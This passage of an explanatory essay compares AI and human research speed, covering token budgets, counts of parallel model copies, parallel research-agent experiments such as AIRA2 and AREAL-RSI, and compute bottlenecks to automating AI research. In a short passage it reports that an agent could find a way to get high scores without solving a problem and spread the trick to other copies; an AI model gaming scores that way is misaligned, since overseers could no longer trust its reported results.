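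Newer models don't need longer for everything. McFadyen and colleagues compared models from successive generations on six benchmarks, counting the output tokens used on tasks each model could solve. Later models used fewer tokens on four of the benchmarks, with the largest savings in cybersecurity and medicine. Token use did not change significantly on FrontierMath or on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. The overall pattern was the same on the tasks that every model could solve. The newer models' main advantage was solving harder tasks and succeeding more often, rather than using fewer tokens.

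The study also measured how a larger budget affects performance. On five of the benchmarks, six models made ten attempts at each task. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each answer it submitted was correct.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in total tokens | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget, in points | Gain from repeated submissions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
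| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains from larger budgets are averages over the six models, and on the first two benchmarks they varied widely between models. The two columns of gains overlap because a model needs tokens to submit again, so adding them would count some gains twice.

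A model can therefore have two speeds on the same kind of problem, so a speed multiple means little without a success rate. On FrontierMath, a model can stop at a million tokens, or it can use up to ten times as many and solve on average 12 more problems per hundred. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget barely raises the success rate.

### Failed attempts

Repeated submissions improved results on all five benchmarks, but they take time. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and only 9 without it. The model needed about a dozen submissions to get most of this gain, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro.

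Retrying doesn't help with every task. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so these tasks were close to the limit of its ability, and its failure rate on easier work would be much lower.

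An example shows how much time such failures can waste. Suppose three tasks would each take a person an hour. A model takes 8.3 minutes per attempt, and a colleague then takes ten minutes to check the result. If two attempts at a task fail, the colleague does it by hand.

- The model always succeeds on one task, which takes 18 minutes with checking.
- On another it succeeds half the time, so the task takes 42.5 minutes on average.
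- It always fails on the last, which takes about 97 minutes, including the hour of work by hand.

The three tasks together take 157.5 minutes instead of 180. The model is 7 times as fast as a person on each successful attempt, but the whole job is only 1.14 times as fast. If a program could check the results instantly, the speedup would be 1.6. If people could also tell in advance which task the model would fail, they would lose no time on failed attempts, and the speedup would be about 1.9.

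Human working time includes time spent on failed attempts, especially in research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison on a "speedrun", a contest to make a highly optimised program finish sooner. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, and most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. A fair comparison must also count a model's failed ideas.

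To compare AI with people, METR had six models work on the same problem, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. It measured how much a model could spend before people could make the same progress for less money. The Decoder reports estimates between $0 and $3,300, while a 1% improvement by people cost about $2,500. These figures measure cost, not speed, but they suggest that the models contributed little on this problem even though they write far faster than people.

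The comparison of finished tasks is more reliable, provided it counts failed attempts and checking. It measures what a user wants to know, while the comparison of rates depends on a speed of human thought that nobody has measured in tokens. Rates are still useful for forecasting the speed of systems that don't exist yet, because chip designs give some idea of future token rates. But a forecast should also state how many tokens the system will probably need for an hour of human work.

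### Does long reasoning slow AI progress?

If the hardest tasks need very long chains of thought (COT), AI might be slow at exactly the work that matters most for further progress. *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, an online post, argues that this would slow "takeoff", the passage from AI below human ability to AI far above it. In the long debate beneath the post, a slow takeoff lasts months or years and a fast one hours or days.

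The argument starts from the finding that extra computing power for reasoning can replace some of the computing power for training. To find out what a model trained with 100 times the compute could do, a company could give its present model 100 times the compute to think with. Performance rises only with the logarithm of either kind of compute, so each step up takes several times as much compute as the last. A new ability would appear first in a system that is slow and expensive to run, and society would have some time to prepare before the ability became cheap to use.

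Critics doubted that the exchange works over such a wide range. One argued that no amount of extra reasoning would let GPT-2, a weak early model, solve problems from a hard math contest. The reply was that GPT-2 had never been trained to reason at length.

A stronger objection is that models work much faster than people. One participant assumed that a person thinks one token per second for eight hours a day. A model writing 100 tokens per second around the clock would then be 300 times as fast. The participant also doubted that very long reasoning helps. If a capable person can solve a problem in a month, a less capable person who has failed at it for 20 years is unlikely to succeed after 20 more. A model that can solve a problem at all would therefore probably do so sooner than a person.

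At 300 times human speed, a model would get through 20 years of thought in about 24 days, slightly less than the capable person's month. But that multiple assumes people think at one token per second. If they think at 380 words per minute, the model is only about 35 times faster and would need nearly seven months. The objection still holds for chains of ordinary length, but for the longest ones it depends on the speed of human thought, the least certain number in the calculation.

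A defender of the post replied that gains are logarithmic, so the fair test is whether someone who fails in 100 months could succeed in 10,000, which is longer than anyone lives. The defender added that even a whole career on one problem is less than 1,000 times as long as two hours of hard thought. That figure is too low, because a career of 80,000 working hours is 40,000 times as long. Human experience therefore covers a wider range than the defender allowed, but it still can't show what someone could do in 10,000 months.

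Other participants objected to calling the takeoff "slower" and preferred "smooth". Extra reasoning gives people access to an ability before they could train a model that has it without the extra reasoning, so advanced AI arrives earlier, even if progress from weak to strong AI is more gradual. Another participant pointed out that a method 100 times more efficient would have the same effect as 100 times the compute, so a single discovery could still produce a sudden jump.

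McFadyen and colleagues' results partly support each side. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, as the objection about long reasoning predicts. But later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets, so the useful length of reasoning isn't fixed. On most of the benchmarks, later models also needed fewer tokens for tasks they could solve. AI's speed advantage is therefore likely to be smallest on hard tasks it has only just become able to do, and to grow as later models solve the same tasks with less reasoning.

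## How many copies can run, and what they add

A company that has just trained a large language model already has the chips to run a great many copies of it. During training, the chips make a forward pass for each token of text, then a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic. Training therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes per token. When it ends, the company can use the same amount of arithmetic to produce new text.

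### Training compute as a bound on copies

Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 begins with GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020. Training it took 3.1 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, and one forward pass takes 3.5 × 10^11, so the training budget would have paid for

(3.1 × 10^23) ÷ (3.5 × 10^11) ≈ 9 × 10^11 forward passes

or about 900 billion tokens. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute gets through about 500 tokens' worth per minute. At that rate, 900 billion tokens take 1.8 billion minutes, or about 3,400 years. These are years without nights or weekends. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, the figure is about 15,000.

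The number of copies depends on how quickly a company spends its training budget. Spread over one year, GPT-3's budget would run 3,400 copies at human speed. The company can also buy more chips after training, which Steinhardt thought might raise the number another tenfold.

For 2030, Steinhardt assumed a training run of 10^28 operations, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. Developers usually split such growth evenly between a larger model and more training text, so the text grows by the square root of 33,000, or about 180. The work-years grow with the text:

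3,400 × 180 ≈ 620,000 work-years

GPT-3 was also about four times too large for its training budget, and correcting for this gives 2.5 million. Steinhardt then replaced the factor of 180 with 100 to allow for a shortage of good text. This should give about 1.4 million, but the published forecast is 1.8 million. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast, which puts a 50% chance on the true figure being between 400,000 and 10 million.

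Steinhardt adds that the copies could do these 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, because each would run at five times human speed. 1.8 million copies could do that, but running them all at once would take enough chips to train the model in 2.4 months. Elsewhere in the forecast, training takes up to 1.2 years. If it took 1.2 years, the chips used for training could run 1.5 million copies at human speed or 300,000 at five times human speed, and the work would take 1.2 years either way.

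The forecast also offers a faster version, with a fifth as many copies running at 125 times human speed. That contradicts Steinhardt's tiling rule, which replaces k³ copies with one that runs k² times as fast. Going from 5 to 125 times human speed is a 25-fold increase, so k = 5 and the number of copies falls by a factor of 125, from 1.8 million to 14,400. Total output is what falls to a fifth, from 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months to 360,000. Steinhardt says the fast copies would finish that work in three days, but they would do only about 14,400 years of work in that time.

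### Later estimates

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that the hardware used to train a powerful future model could run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. *Counting AGIs*, an online essay, quotes this claim and an older estimate that GPT-4's developers could have run about 300,000 copies of that model, each writing 10 words per second.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a companion to Kokotajlo and Lifland's projections, forecasts that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. These copies would use only 6% of the company's computing power, mostly on chips specialised for running models. In AI 2027's main scenario, the company builds data centres that can train a model with 10^28 operations, the amount Steinhardt expected for 2030.

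Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, started from the computers that OpenAI already had. They estimated its output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, using both its stock of chips and the number of messages ChatGPT sends. They then converted tokens into workers in two ways:

- A person thinks about 240,000 tokens' worth in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to 80 million workers.
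- GPT-5 needs between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for eight hours' worth of METR's software tasks, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Their combined median is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain would have given only about 100,000, so the choice of conversion matters far more than uncertainty about the chips.

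A digital worker in this sense is a day's human work, which is different from a running copy. About 2.2 million instances writing 100 tokens per second around the clock would produce 19 trillion tokens a day, so each would count as roughly three workers. Tokens per day therefore give a fairer comparison of the estimates:

| Estimate | Population | Chips | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, GPT-3 | 3,400 copies at human speed | Training budget spread over a year | 2.5 billion |
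| Quoted in *Counting AGIs*, GPT-4 | 300,000 copies at 10 words per second | Those used for training | 350 billion |
| Steinhardt, 2030 | 1.5 million copies at human speed | Those used for training | 1.1 trillion |
| Denain and colleagues, OpenAI in 2025 | 7 million workers | All those used to run models | 19 trillion |
| AI 2027, end of 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed | 6% of one company's computing power | 58 trillion |

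By this measure, OpenAI produced more in 2025 than Steinhardt's training cluster would in 2030, mainly because OpenAI's models are smaller than the one Steinhardt projected. Steinhardt's figures imply about 2 × 10^13 operations per token in 2030, while Epoch AI, the research institute that published the count of digital workers, estimates that GPT-5 uses 1 to 6 × 10^11. If companies return to much larger models, the same chips will run far fewer copies.

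In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of AI copies could grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. The number could grow this fast because the cost of running a model of fixed ability has fallen about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. A year of such growth would turn 7 million workers into 175 million, all still at GPT-5's level.

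MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that once AI does as much research as people, its research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year. This assumes that effort rises in proportion to the number of AI copies, which they call reasonable but open to disagreement. They measure effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much, so the assumption holds only if each new copy can replace as many people as the earlier ones did. They expect even faster growth if companies use some of the gains to run smarter models.

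All these figures describe what the chips could run. Controlled tests of parallel research agents published in 2026 used far fewer on one problem, with up to eight at Meta and four at Ant Group. A digital worker is also not necessarily a good employee. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute tested six models on its own work tasks in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee.

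### What a thousand copies are worth

Economists often assume that the output of research rises with the number of researchers L as

research output ∝ L^λ

where λ is between 0 and 1. The economist Charles Jones used such an exponent in a 1995 model of growth, to allow for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, a thousand researchers achieve a thousand times as much as one. If λ is 0.75, they achieve 178 times as much, and if it is 0.5, only 32 times. With λ at 0.5, a population that grows 25-fold in a year raises output fivefold.

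The exponent λ also determines whether an operator should prefer many copies or fast ones. Under the tiling rule, an operator can replace 1,000 instances with one that runs 100 times as fast. If λ is 0.5, the fast instance is worth about three times as much as the 1,000 slow ones, although it produces only a tenth of the tokens. The fast instance is worth more whenever λ is below 2/3, since k³ copies are worth k^(3λ) and one instance running k² times as fast is worth k². For Steinhardt's 2030 model, an exponent of 0.5 would make 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed worth more than twice as much as 1.8 million at five times. These comparisons leave out fixed hardware delays and time spent waiting for experiments.

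Values of λ estimated for people may not apply to copies of a model. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and each of 100 researchers picks one at random. They will try only about 63 of the ideas, because some researchers will pick the same one. Copies could easily avoid this if a program assigned each a different idea. Without such a program, they might do worse than people, because copies with the same training and instructions tend to choose the same ideas. Even with one, they would miss any idea that the model would never generate.

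Shared blind spots limit checking as well. If ten independent reviewers each overlook a given error 20% of the time, all ten will overlook it about once in ten million cases. But copies of a model that can't recognise one error in ten will all miss those errors, however many copies check the work.

A model's failures can be heavily concentrated on certain tasks. In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 failed all six attempts on about a third of the tasks near its limit. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have done so on only one task in 64. More copies would have helped mainly with the tasks that GPT-5 solved on some attempts but not others.

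### Steps that must follow one another

Even a thousand varied and well-coordinated researchers can't shorten a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems for AI have this form, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems change. It claims that progress on these problems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computing.

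They illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard one, each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

Formally, a problem of size N is parallel if a network can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of log N, while the network's width grows no faster than some power of N. Otherwise the problem is inherently serial. For a problem of size one million, log N is about 20 (in base 2), so a parallel method might need 20² = 400 steps where a step-by-step method needs a million. A network can sometimes save steps by becoming exponentially wider, but it would soon be too large to build.

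One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, eight rules set each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Nobody knows an efficient general way to find the state after a million steps without working through the steps in between. Most computer scientists believe that no such shortcut exists, and Liu and colleagues assume this, but nobody has proved it.

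A single forward pass has a fixed number of steps, but a model can take more steps, one after another, by using a chain of thought. Inherently serial problems require steps to be done in order, so the speed of one instance matters more for them than the number of instances. Liu and colleagues recommend investing in faster sequential hardware as well as more parallel chips.

The hypothesis covers only the hardest cases of each problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most of the cases that arise in practice, or come close enough to be useful. A laboratory therefore can't use their theory to work out how much of its research is serial, and would have to run experiments with different numbers of agents to find out.

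### When parallel research agents stop helping

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment at Meta, which used 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. An agent's score was the percentage of human entries it would have beaten.

In AIRA2, a central program stores every solution found so far, with its score. As soon as an agent is free, the program gives it an earlier solution to improve or, 15% of the time, two to combine, without waiting for other agents to finish. The program usually picks solutions with high scores. The agent writes code, runs trials on its own GPU and submits the result, which the program scores on data whose answers the agent can't see.

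The following scores are averages for agents that used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro model. Each has a standard error of about 4 points.

| Set-up | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four agents, sharing solutions | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight agents, sharing solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight agents, not sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
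| Eight agents, reporting their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Four agents got as far in three hours as one did in 24. Another four added perhaps 3 points in the first three hours, but made no measurable difference after a day. Each agent had its own GPU, so the gains come from extra experiment compute as well as extra labour. With a fixed number of GPUs, more agents would probably have added less.

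Eight agents that didn't share solutions were soon well ahead of a single agent, but after three days the scores were almost the same. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that copies working separately mostly reach the same result sooner. However, these agents also kept no memory of their own attempts after each submission, which may partly explain why they lost their lead.

Unreliable scoring wasted just as much of the extra labour. When eight agents reported their own scores, they did no better after 24 hours than one agent with hidden, consistent scoring, and then they stopped improving. A lucky split of the data or a bug in the scoring code could make a poor solution look excellent, and later attempts would build on it.

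Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight agents. For N agents working for t hours (with logarithms in base 10),

score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

For one day's work, this formula predicts a score of 74 with eight agents and 87 with a thousand. The second figure is very speculative, because a thousand agents is 125 times the largest team tested and the formula assumes that enough agents will eventually reach 100. The formula also predicts that going from four agents to eight adds nearly 4 points after 72 hours, but the measured scores show no gain.

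The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed budget of GPU-hours between the number of agents and the time each one works. If the budget doubles, both should increase to about 1.4 times their previous values. A laboratory with enough GPU-hours to run a thousand agents for one day would do better to run 114 agents for nearly nine days, if it could wait.

A better model helped more than a larger team. Replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 raised the 24-hour score of a team of eight agents by nearly 10 points, while doubling the team from four agents to eight had raised it by less than one point. But some of the winning Kaggle solutions are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues can't rule out that agents partly recalled them. If they did, extra attempts might help by giving a model more chances to recall a solution.

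*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents should share findings. Four agents each worked on the whole of the same task, rewriting a small GPU program to run faster. They either worked independently, shared their findings, or shared their findings and also had different specialist roles. Zhou and colleagues tried all three set-ups on four tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna.

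Sharing alone produced faster programs on all four tasks with Astra, but with Luna it helped on one task and made the programs 13% and 31% slower on two others. Sharing combined with roles gave the fastest program in all seven cases where the agents succeeded, with running times 2% to 28% shorter than when the agents worked independently. In the eighth case, Luna failed in every set-up.

AREAL-RSI also limits what agents share. A leader agent can pass a finding that seems well supported to any agent that might use it, but it can bring only one more agent into an unsolved problem. Otherwise the whole team might chase the same doubtful explanation. The results fit this reasoning but don't establish it, because Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs and didn't test the rule separately. They also didn't vary the number of agents, so the study can't show whether a fifth or a fiftieth agent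 would still help.

In a separate comparison on seven such tasks, each member of a team had as much time as a single agent working alone. With both Luna and Astra, the team's programs achieved average speedups about a third higher than the single agent's. As in AIRA2, using a better model helped more than adding agents. Switching the single agent from Luna to Astra raised its average speedup from 1.74 to 6.28.

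### What copies do better than human teams

Copies of a model have identical weights, so a company can train one and install the new weights in all the rest, whereas each member of a human team has to learn a skill separately. Steinhardt, who credits the argument to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, describes a service that collects small weight changes from millions of conversations, averages them and sends the result to every copy. A million copies learning at human speed would together gain more than 2,500 years of experience each day.

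That figure assumes that a model learns as much from a day's experience as a person does. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do. A million copies may therefore gather experience very quickly but learn much less from it than a million people would.

The agents in AIRA2 and AREAL-RSI shared what they learned by passing on code and written findings, without changing their weights. In an AIRA2 contest about magnetic interactions between atoms, one agent added a second prediction task to an earlier solution, and the score fell. The next agent saw that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, so it trained a larger model for longer and reached bronze-medal standard. Another agent then borrowed a way of preparing the data from a much weaker solution, and the combined solution eventually reached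 gold. None of the earlier AI systems that Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared had won a medal in that contest.

A human team could have made the same discoveries, but its members would have needed time to understand one another's code. Copies can take over each other's work within minutes, at any hour, and the central program saves even failed attempts for later use. Mistakes can spread just as fast. If one agent finds a way to get a high score without solving the problem, all the others get the trick through a shared record.

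## From faster thinking to faster AI research

Because research needs experiments as well as labour, multiplying the labour by ten raises the pace of research less than tenfold. The size of the shortfall depends on how far extra thinking can make up for scarce experiment compute, and researchers disagree about how far it can.

### The research cycle

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model learns more if its training text comes in order of difficulty. One researcher has the idea and another writes the code. The experiment trains two small models on the same text in different orders. The team then compares the scores and decides whether to drop the idea, change it or try it on a larger model. The table gives invented durations for this cycle, before and after everything the researchers do themselves becomes ten times faster.

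| Step | Days before | Days after | Does it wait on experiment compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1 | 0.1 | No |
| Code | 3 | 0.3 | Only for short trial runs |
| Experiment | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Analysis | 1 | 0.1 | Only if the team repeats a run to check the result |
| Decision | 1 | 0.1 | No, but a larger test starts a new cycle |
| Whole cycle | 10 | 4.6 | |

The cycle runs 2.2 times faster, so the team wants to run 2.2 times as many experiments a month. If the laboratory's chips were already fully in use, the team can't run that many experiments of the same size, and new ones have to wait.

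Many laboratories may already be in this position. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research organisation Forethought interviewed AI researchers about a future with abundant AI labour. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one described an existing backlog of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the final training runs of its products took 10%.

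Faster researchers can still get more out of the same chips. They can think longer about which experiment to run, write more efficient code, stop failing runs early and look for smaller tests that answer the same question. Economists use production functions, formulas that relate inputs to output, to estimate how well this extra research effort can substitute for more chips.

### Two formulas for labour and compute

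Let L be research labour and K experiment compute, each measured relative to its old level, so that both start at 1. The pace of research is the rate at which compute multipliers arrive, also relative to the old rate. In the Cobb–Douglas function,

pace = K^a × L^(1 − a)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. With equal weights (a = 1/2), fixed compute and ten times the labour, the pace rises to √10, or about 3.2. Labour can always replace compute to some degree, so the pace has no upper limit, but each gain costs more than the last. A tenfold pace takes 100 times the labour, and a hundredfold pace takes 10,000 times.

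The CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", adds a number ρ for how easily one input replaces the other:

pace = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches 0, this becomes the Cobb–Douglas function. If ρ is negative, scarce compute limits the pace, however much labour is added. With ρ = −0.4, equal weights and ten times the labour, L^ρ is about 0.4, the sum in brackets is about 0.7, and the pace is 0.7^(−2.5), or about 2.4. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

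Tom Davidson applies the CES formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gives labour and compute equal weights throughout and treats the weight as less important than ρ. But if markets are competitive, the weight of compute should equal its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill's essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), puts that share between 0.59 and 0.75, with a central value of about two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate, consistent estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. The table gives results for both weights when labour is multiplied by ten and compute is fixed.

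| ρ | Pace, equal weights | Ceiling, equal weights | Pace, compute weight 2/3 | Ceiling, compute weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | None | 2.2 | None |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 32 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

With ten times the labour, every entry lies between 1.4 and 3.2, so the choice of formula matters less than readers might expect from the debate about it. The ceilings differ far more, and they depend strongly on the weight given to compute. With ρ = −0.2, raising that weight from a half to two thirds cuts the ceiling from 32 to less than 8.

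The progress multiple is lower still if it also counts progress from larger training runs. If better methods account for half of normal progress, a research pace of 3.2 gives a progress multiple of (3.2 + 1)/2, or 2.1. A pace of 1.4 gives 1.2.

### Cotra's backward calculation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, reverses this reasoning. She starts from METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic have been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, then asks how much faster the researchers must be working if AI caused the speedup.

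The calculation begins with "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, the whole acceleration has to come from the methods. Let s be their normal share of progress and m the factor by which they speed up. For overall progress to double,

s × m + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

Cotra puts m at 2.5 to 3, which implies that methods normally supply between half and two thirds of progress. Published growth rates support this range. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that each year better methods make training 3 to 10 times as efficient and the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. If training compute grows as fast as the stock of chips, m is between 2.5 and 3.1. The step also assumes that progress on the index METR used is proportional to growth in effective compute.

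Cotra then widens the range to 2–3, because nobody knows exactly how large the speedup is or how much of it AI caused. The lower end now falls short of doubled progress, because if methods supply half of progress, doubling their pace raises overall progress only 1.5-fold.

The next step goes from methods to labour. Cotra uses the Cobb–Douglas function with roughly equal weights, so labour has to rise by the square of the increase in pace, or 4 to 9 times. Experiment compute need not stand still for this, as long as it grows no faster than it used to. Other assumptions give very different results:

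| Formula | Labour needed for twice the pace | Labour needed for three times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, equal weights | 4 times | 9 times |
| Cobb–Douglas, compute weight 2/3 | 8 times | 27 times |
| CES with ρ = −0.4, equal weights | 5 times | 22 times |
| CES with ρ = −0.4, compute weight 2/3 | 26 times | Impossible |

Cotra's choice requires the least labour of the four. A smaller weight for compute would require even less, but the spending estimates suggest a larger weight.

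The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory that improves its methods faster also uses up the easy ideas faster, so it needs more and more labour to hold the new pace. Normal hiring was enough to offset this only at the old pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the labour multiple must be about ten, but calls this very uncertain.

Ten looks low by other estimates. Figures that Ho and Whitfill collected for OpenAI imply that research effort must roughly double each time efficiency doubles to maintain the same pace. Suppose methods normally make training three times as efficient each year, and AI doubles that pace for six months. The laboratory is then half a year ahead, so its training is √3, or about 1.7, times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Maintaining the doubled pace now takes 1.7 times as much research effort and, by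 Cotra's square rule, three times as much labour. The labour required therefore rises from 4 times the normal amount to 12 times. If AI triples the pace for those six months instead, it rises from 9 times to 81 times.

The estimated returns to research effort behind this calculation are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill point out that laboratories also use ideas from universities and other companies. The laboratories' research inputs may therefore have grown more slowly than the figures suggest, in which case the true returns would be higher. If efficiency quadrupled with each doubling of effort, the requirements would be 7 and 27 instead of 12 and 81. On the other hand, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that the estimates come from years in which compute grew rapidly. Some gains credited to research may have come from the extra compute, in which case the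 true returns would be lower.

Anthropic staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about 12-fold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure of ten. The agreement is weak support, since reasonable inputs to the calculation could have given anything from 4 to 81. People's estimates of their own speedup also tend to include work they would not have done without AI. If 12 is nevertheless right, and AI did double progress, then compute must limit research only slightly.

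Cotra compares a labour multiple of ten to a "time warp" in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring more people, however many it hired.

### How tightly compute limits research

The sceptics' case for a ceiling relies on evidence from other industries. Davidson quotes an Epoch AI argument based on a study of American manufacturing, where labour and capital substitute for each other poorly (ρ of about −0.4). Economists' estimates of ρ in other settings range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Applied to AI research with equal weights on labour and capital, these values give ceilings between 2-fold and 100-fold.

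Davidson expects compute to limit research only after AI has multiplied research labour many times over. He argues this partly because the economic estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and researchers now apply them to changes of a thousandfold or more. The estimates also compare numbers of workers, not how fast or clever they are. Over longer periods, estimates of ρ tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have in abundance. Fast AI researchers might complete such a reorganisation in weeks.

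Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than a given amount of compute. When better methods halve the compute needed to train a model, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and these don't take less compute as the models grow. Davidson answers that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet progress didn't slow.

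Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings implausible. He thinks unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could probably improve AI at least ten times as fast as people do now, because they would have many ways to save compute. Forethought's essay settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, but this conclusion depends on the equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, ρ = −0.2 gives a ceiling below 8, so Davidson's minimum of ten would require a higher ρ.

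The choice between values of ρ from −0.2 to 0 also matters earlier than Davidson says. Davidson puts the point where it starts to make much difference at about a 100,000-fold increase in labour. But with equal weights and 1,000 times the labour, the formula gives a pace of 10 for ρ = −0.2 and 32 for ρ = 0. With ten times the labour, the gap is small, as Davidson says.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour, or labour with compute. The method relies on prices, because a company that can easily replace one input with the other should buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper. The paper measures this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of 1 is the Cobb–Douglas case, and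 an elasticity of 0 means that extra labour is useless without extra compute.

The price of computing fell steeply while wages changed little, and the companies bought far more computing power per employee. Counting compute in raw operations, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. These experiments became more expensive, and the companies kept paying for them instead of relying more on staff. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically compatible with 0.

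If labour and compute have equal weights, the estimate for raw compute implies that ten times the labour would raise the pace 4.6-fold. With an elasticity of 0, it would not raise the pace at all. We can't tell from the data which is closer. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed a constant ratio of research compute to training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They also treated all employees as equally fast and able, so we can learn little from the results about researchers who think ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

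Much of the dispute depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. A central question in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* is whether key improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales. Researchers who could run only small experiments might overlook them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that is consistent with this, in which methods for initial training improve 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale.

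This weakens Davidson's argument based on the past ten years, because large training runs may have supplied part of the progress that seemed to need no large experiments. It doesn't rule out other ways around the shortage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several, including better extrapolation from small tests, methods that rely less on compute, and advances that need no experiments.

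Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of past data will help. The usual model of research comes from the study of whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how much work people can do in parallel. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to groups of researchers and measuring how much each group discovers. They also want to test how well methods found in small training runs work in larger ones. Only a few companies could afford the largest of these tests.

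### The slow corporation

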